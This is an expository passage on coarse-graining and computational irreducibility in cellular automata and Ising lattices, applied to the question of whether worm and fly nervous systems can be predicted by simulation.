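Israeli and Goldenfeld tried to predict coarse features of automata instead of every cell. For rule 146, they grouped the cells in threes and wrote 1 for a full triplet (111) and 0 for any other. In one example, the coarse values were 01110 at the start and 00100 after three steps of rule 146. One step of rule 128 makes the same change.

This works for every starting row. The combinations in the rule show that three 1s in a row can arise only where there were five in a row one step earlier. By the same reasoning, there were seven two steps earlier and nine three steps earlier. Nine 1s in a row also always shrink to three in three steps. A triplet is therefore full after three steps exactly when it and both its neighbours were full at the start, which is rule 128.

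Suppose we remove the single 1 near the left end of the starting row. After three steps, the first six cells are 101010 instead of 000000, but neither triplet is full in either case. A difference like this can spread through the row without limit and never affect the prediction about full triplets.

The prediction is exact, but full triplets soon become rare. If we choose the starting cells by tossing a coin, a triplet is full after three steps only if nine particular cells all started as 1, which has a chance of 1 in 512. After six steps, fifteen particular cells must all have started as 1, and the chance is 1 in 32,768. Almost everything rule 146 goes on to do is too fine for this description to show.

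Israeli and Goldenfeld found a coarse description for 240 of the 256 rules. In a longer paper, *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems*, they suspect that limited computing power kept them from finding one for the other 16. They succeeded with rule 110, the one with a proof of irreducibility, but we learn almost nothing from predicting the coarse description they found. The sequence 01010 can be present at the start, but the rule never produces it. If we write 1 for a block of five cells that is 01010 and 0 for any other block, the coarse description becomes all 0s and stays that way.

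Their best example of a useful description therefore concerns a rule that may not be irreducible, and their example of a provably irreducible rule has a trivial description. They do show that a system can be irreducible and still have a useful description. In this system, each cell has two separate values, one that follows rule 110 and one that follows rule 128. The whole system is irreducible, but the second value alone is easy to predict. The construction is artificial, but a brain could resemble it if some of its circuits were hard to predict and had little effect on the muscles.

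Israeli and Goldenfeld also required their coarse descriptions to match the automaton exactly. *Prediction* (2010) emphasises that asking for approximate answers can make even an irreducible system manageable. Neuroscientists would be happy with a model that usually predicts a fly's turning rate to within 10 percent, so they can use many descriptions that would fail Israeli and Goldenfeld's test.

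### A lattice that nobody can solve in general

Gu, Weedbrook and colleagues (2008), in *More Really is Different*, considered Anderson's examples largely speculative and looked for a proof that some large-scale properties cannot be derived from a description of a system's parts. They used the Ising lattice, a grid of spins that are each 0 or 1. Physicists introduced it as a model of magnets, and it has since been applied to other systems, including neural activity. The energy of the lattice depends on the spins and on how each one interacts with its neighbours. In Gu and colleagues' version, the same block of interactions repeats forever, so a short list of interactions completely describes an infinite lattice.

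Their proof turns such a lattice into a computer. The lattice computes by settling into its state of lowest energy, as a simple example shows. Let two neighbouring spins s and r have the energy

E = 1 − s − r + 2·s·r

The energy of the two spins, s and r, is 0 when they differ and 1 when they are the same. If a magnetic field holds s at 1, the energy is lowest when r is 0, and if the field holds s at 0, the energy is lowest when r is 1. The pair therefore computes the logical operation NOT. Larger blocks of spins can compute any other logical function.

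Gu and colleagues joined such blocks so that each layer takes its inputs from the layer before. The layers represent successive steps of a cellular automaton, and a field along one edge sets its starting row. If the automaton is universal, the lowest-energy state contains the entire history of a computation that may never end. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can determine, for every possible computation, whether it will stop. Such questions are called undecidable.

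To extend the result to large-scale averages, Gu and colleagues added large "magnifier" blocks, which are all 1s or all 0s depending on the value of a single cell of the automaton. These blocks largely determine the lattice's magnetisation, the share of its spins that are 1, so the outcome of the computation can be read from the magnetisation. Therefore, no program can work out the magnetisation of every such lattice, even from a complete description of the interactions. The same is true of several other averages that physicists care about.

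The theorem rules out a method that works for all these lattices. It doesn't show that any particular lattice of interest is hard, and Gu and colleagues acknowledge that many can be solved. The theorem also covers only the lowest-energy state, which a material reaches only at absolute zero. They expected a similar result at higher temperatures but didn't prove one.

The most important limitation for biology is that the lattice is infinite. Gu and colleagues reply that infinite systems are essential for understanding real ones, and phase transitions are a good example. *More is the Same; Phase Transitions and Mean Field Theories* (2009) explains that, strictly speaking, a finite model magnet has no phase transition. The magnet's magnetisation passes smoothly through zero as the field reverses. But the change gets steeper as the magnet gets larger, until it looks like the sudden jump of an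 infinite magnet.

Undecidability doesn't carry over to finite systems in this gradual way. For any finite lattice, a program can try every arrangement of the spins and pick the one with the lowest energy. A 10 by 10 lattice has 2¹⁰⁰, or about 1.3 × 10³⁰, arrangements. Trying them all would take far too long but would eventually give the right answer.

Palessandro (2026), in *Prestatability in the Macroscopic Limit*, reaches a similar conclusion about a different question, whether we can know in advance which large-scale variables we will need to describe a system. In a finite deterministic system, every history eventually repeats, so we can follow it until it does and list the variables that mattered. In an infinite system, it can be undecidable whether some variables will matter, even when we have a complete list of candidates. Palessandro adds that the search may be hopeless in practice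 for a large finite system.

### Applying this to a worm

The voltages in a worm's nervous system vary continuously, but noise hides very small differences, so the number of distinguishable states is finite. If we could distinguish 100 voltage levels in each of the 302 neurons, there would be 100³⁰², or 10⁶⁰⁴, possible states. Searching them all is infeasible, but predicting one worm's life doesn't require it.

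A worm lives for about three weeks, or 1.8 billion milliseconds. If a simple model did one calculation per millisecond for each of the 7,283 chemical synapses and gap junctions in the revised wiring diagram, simulating a whole life would take about 13 trillion calculations. A computer that does a billion a second would finish in under four hours. A good model would need more calculations for each connection, as well as a body and surroundings. Even so, irreducibility would be a small problem for a worm, because it would only mean that we had to run the simulation, and we would have enough computing power to do so.

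If a simulation includes noise, such as synapses that sometimes fail at random, even complete knowledge of the neurons at one moment isn't enough to predict exactly what they will do next. Modellers can then only predict how likely each behaviour is, which they estimate by running the simulation many times. There may be a shortcut for calculating these probabilities even if there is none for predicting an individual run.

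Nobody has proved that any animal's brain is irreducible. Even a proof that a brain could carry out any computation wouldn't show that all its behaviour is hard to predict. The 6502 chip can run any program that fits in its memory, but an engineer can predict what its adder will do without simulating the transistors. A thirsty fly's response to water may be more like the adder than like an arbitrary program.

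### Impossible, expensive or unknown

Few predictions about a real animal would remain impossible no matter how much our methods improved. The clearest case is predicting the exact spikes of a chaotic circuit far in the future, because small errors grow so fast. If Chalmers is right, it is also impossible to deduce what an animal feels from physical facts alone. Undecidability results about infinite lattices don't apply to real animals, which are finite.

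Many more questions are difficult only because they take so much computation. If one run of a worm simulation took a second, testing every pair of silenced neurons would take about 13 hours. Testing every group of six would take about a trillion runs, or about 32,000 years on one computer. Theory is most valuable for questions like these, because one inequality can replace any number of runs. Even a single run of a detailed mammal model takes a lot of computation. At its reported speed, the detailed model of rat touch cortex would take more than 1,700 years to simulate two years of a rat's life. Faster computers will shorten these times, as will simpler models that still give the right answers.

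For the worm and the fly, though, the main obstacle at present is missing data, as shown by what improves a model's predictions. Creamer and colleagues' worm model succeeded because of measured responses, not elaborate equations. The escape pathway in Minnick and colleagues' simulated fly worked only after they added a stand-in for the missing gap junctions, and extra computing would not have revealed that those junctions exist.
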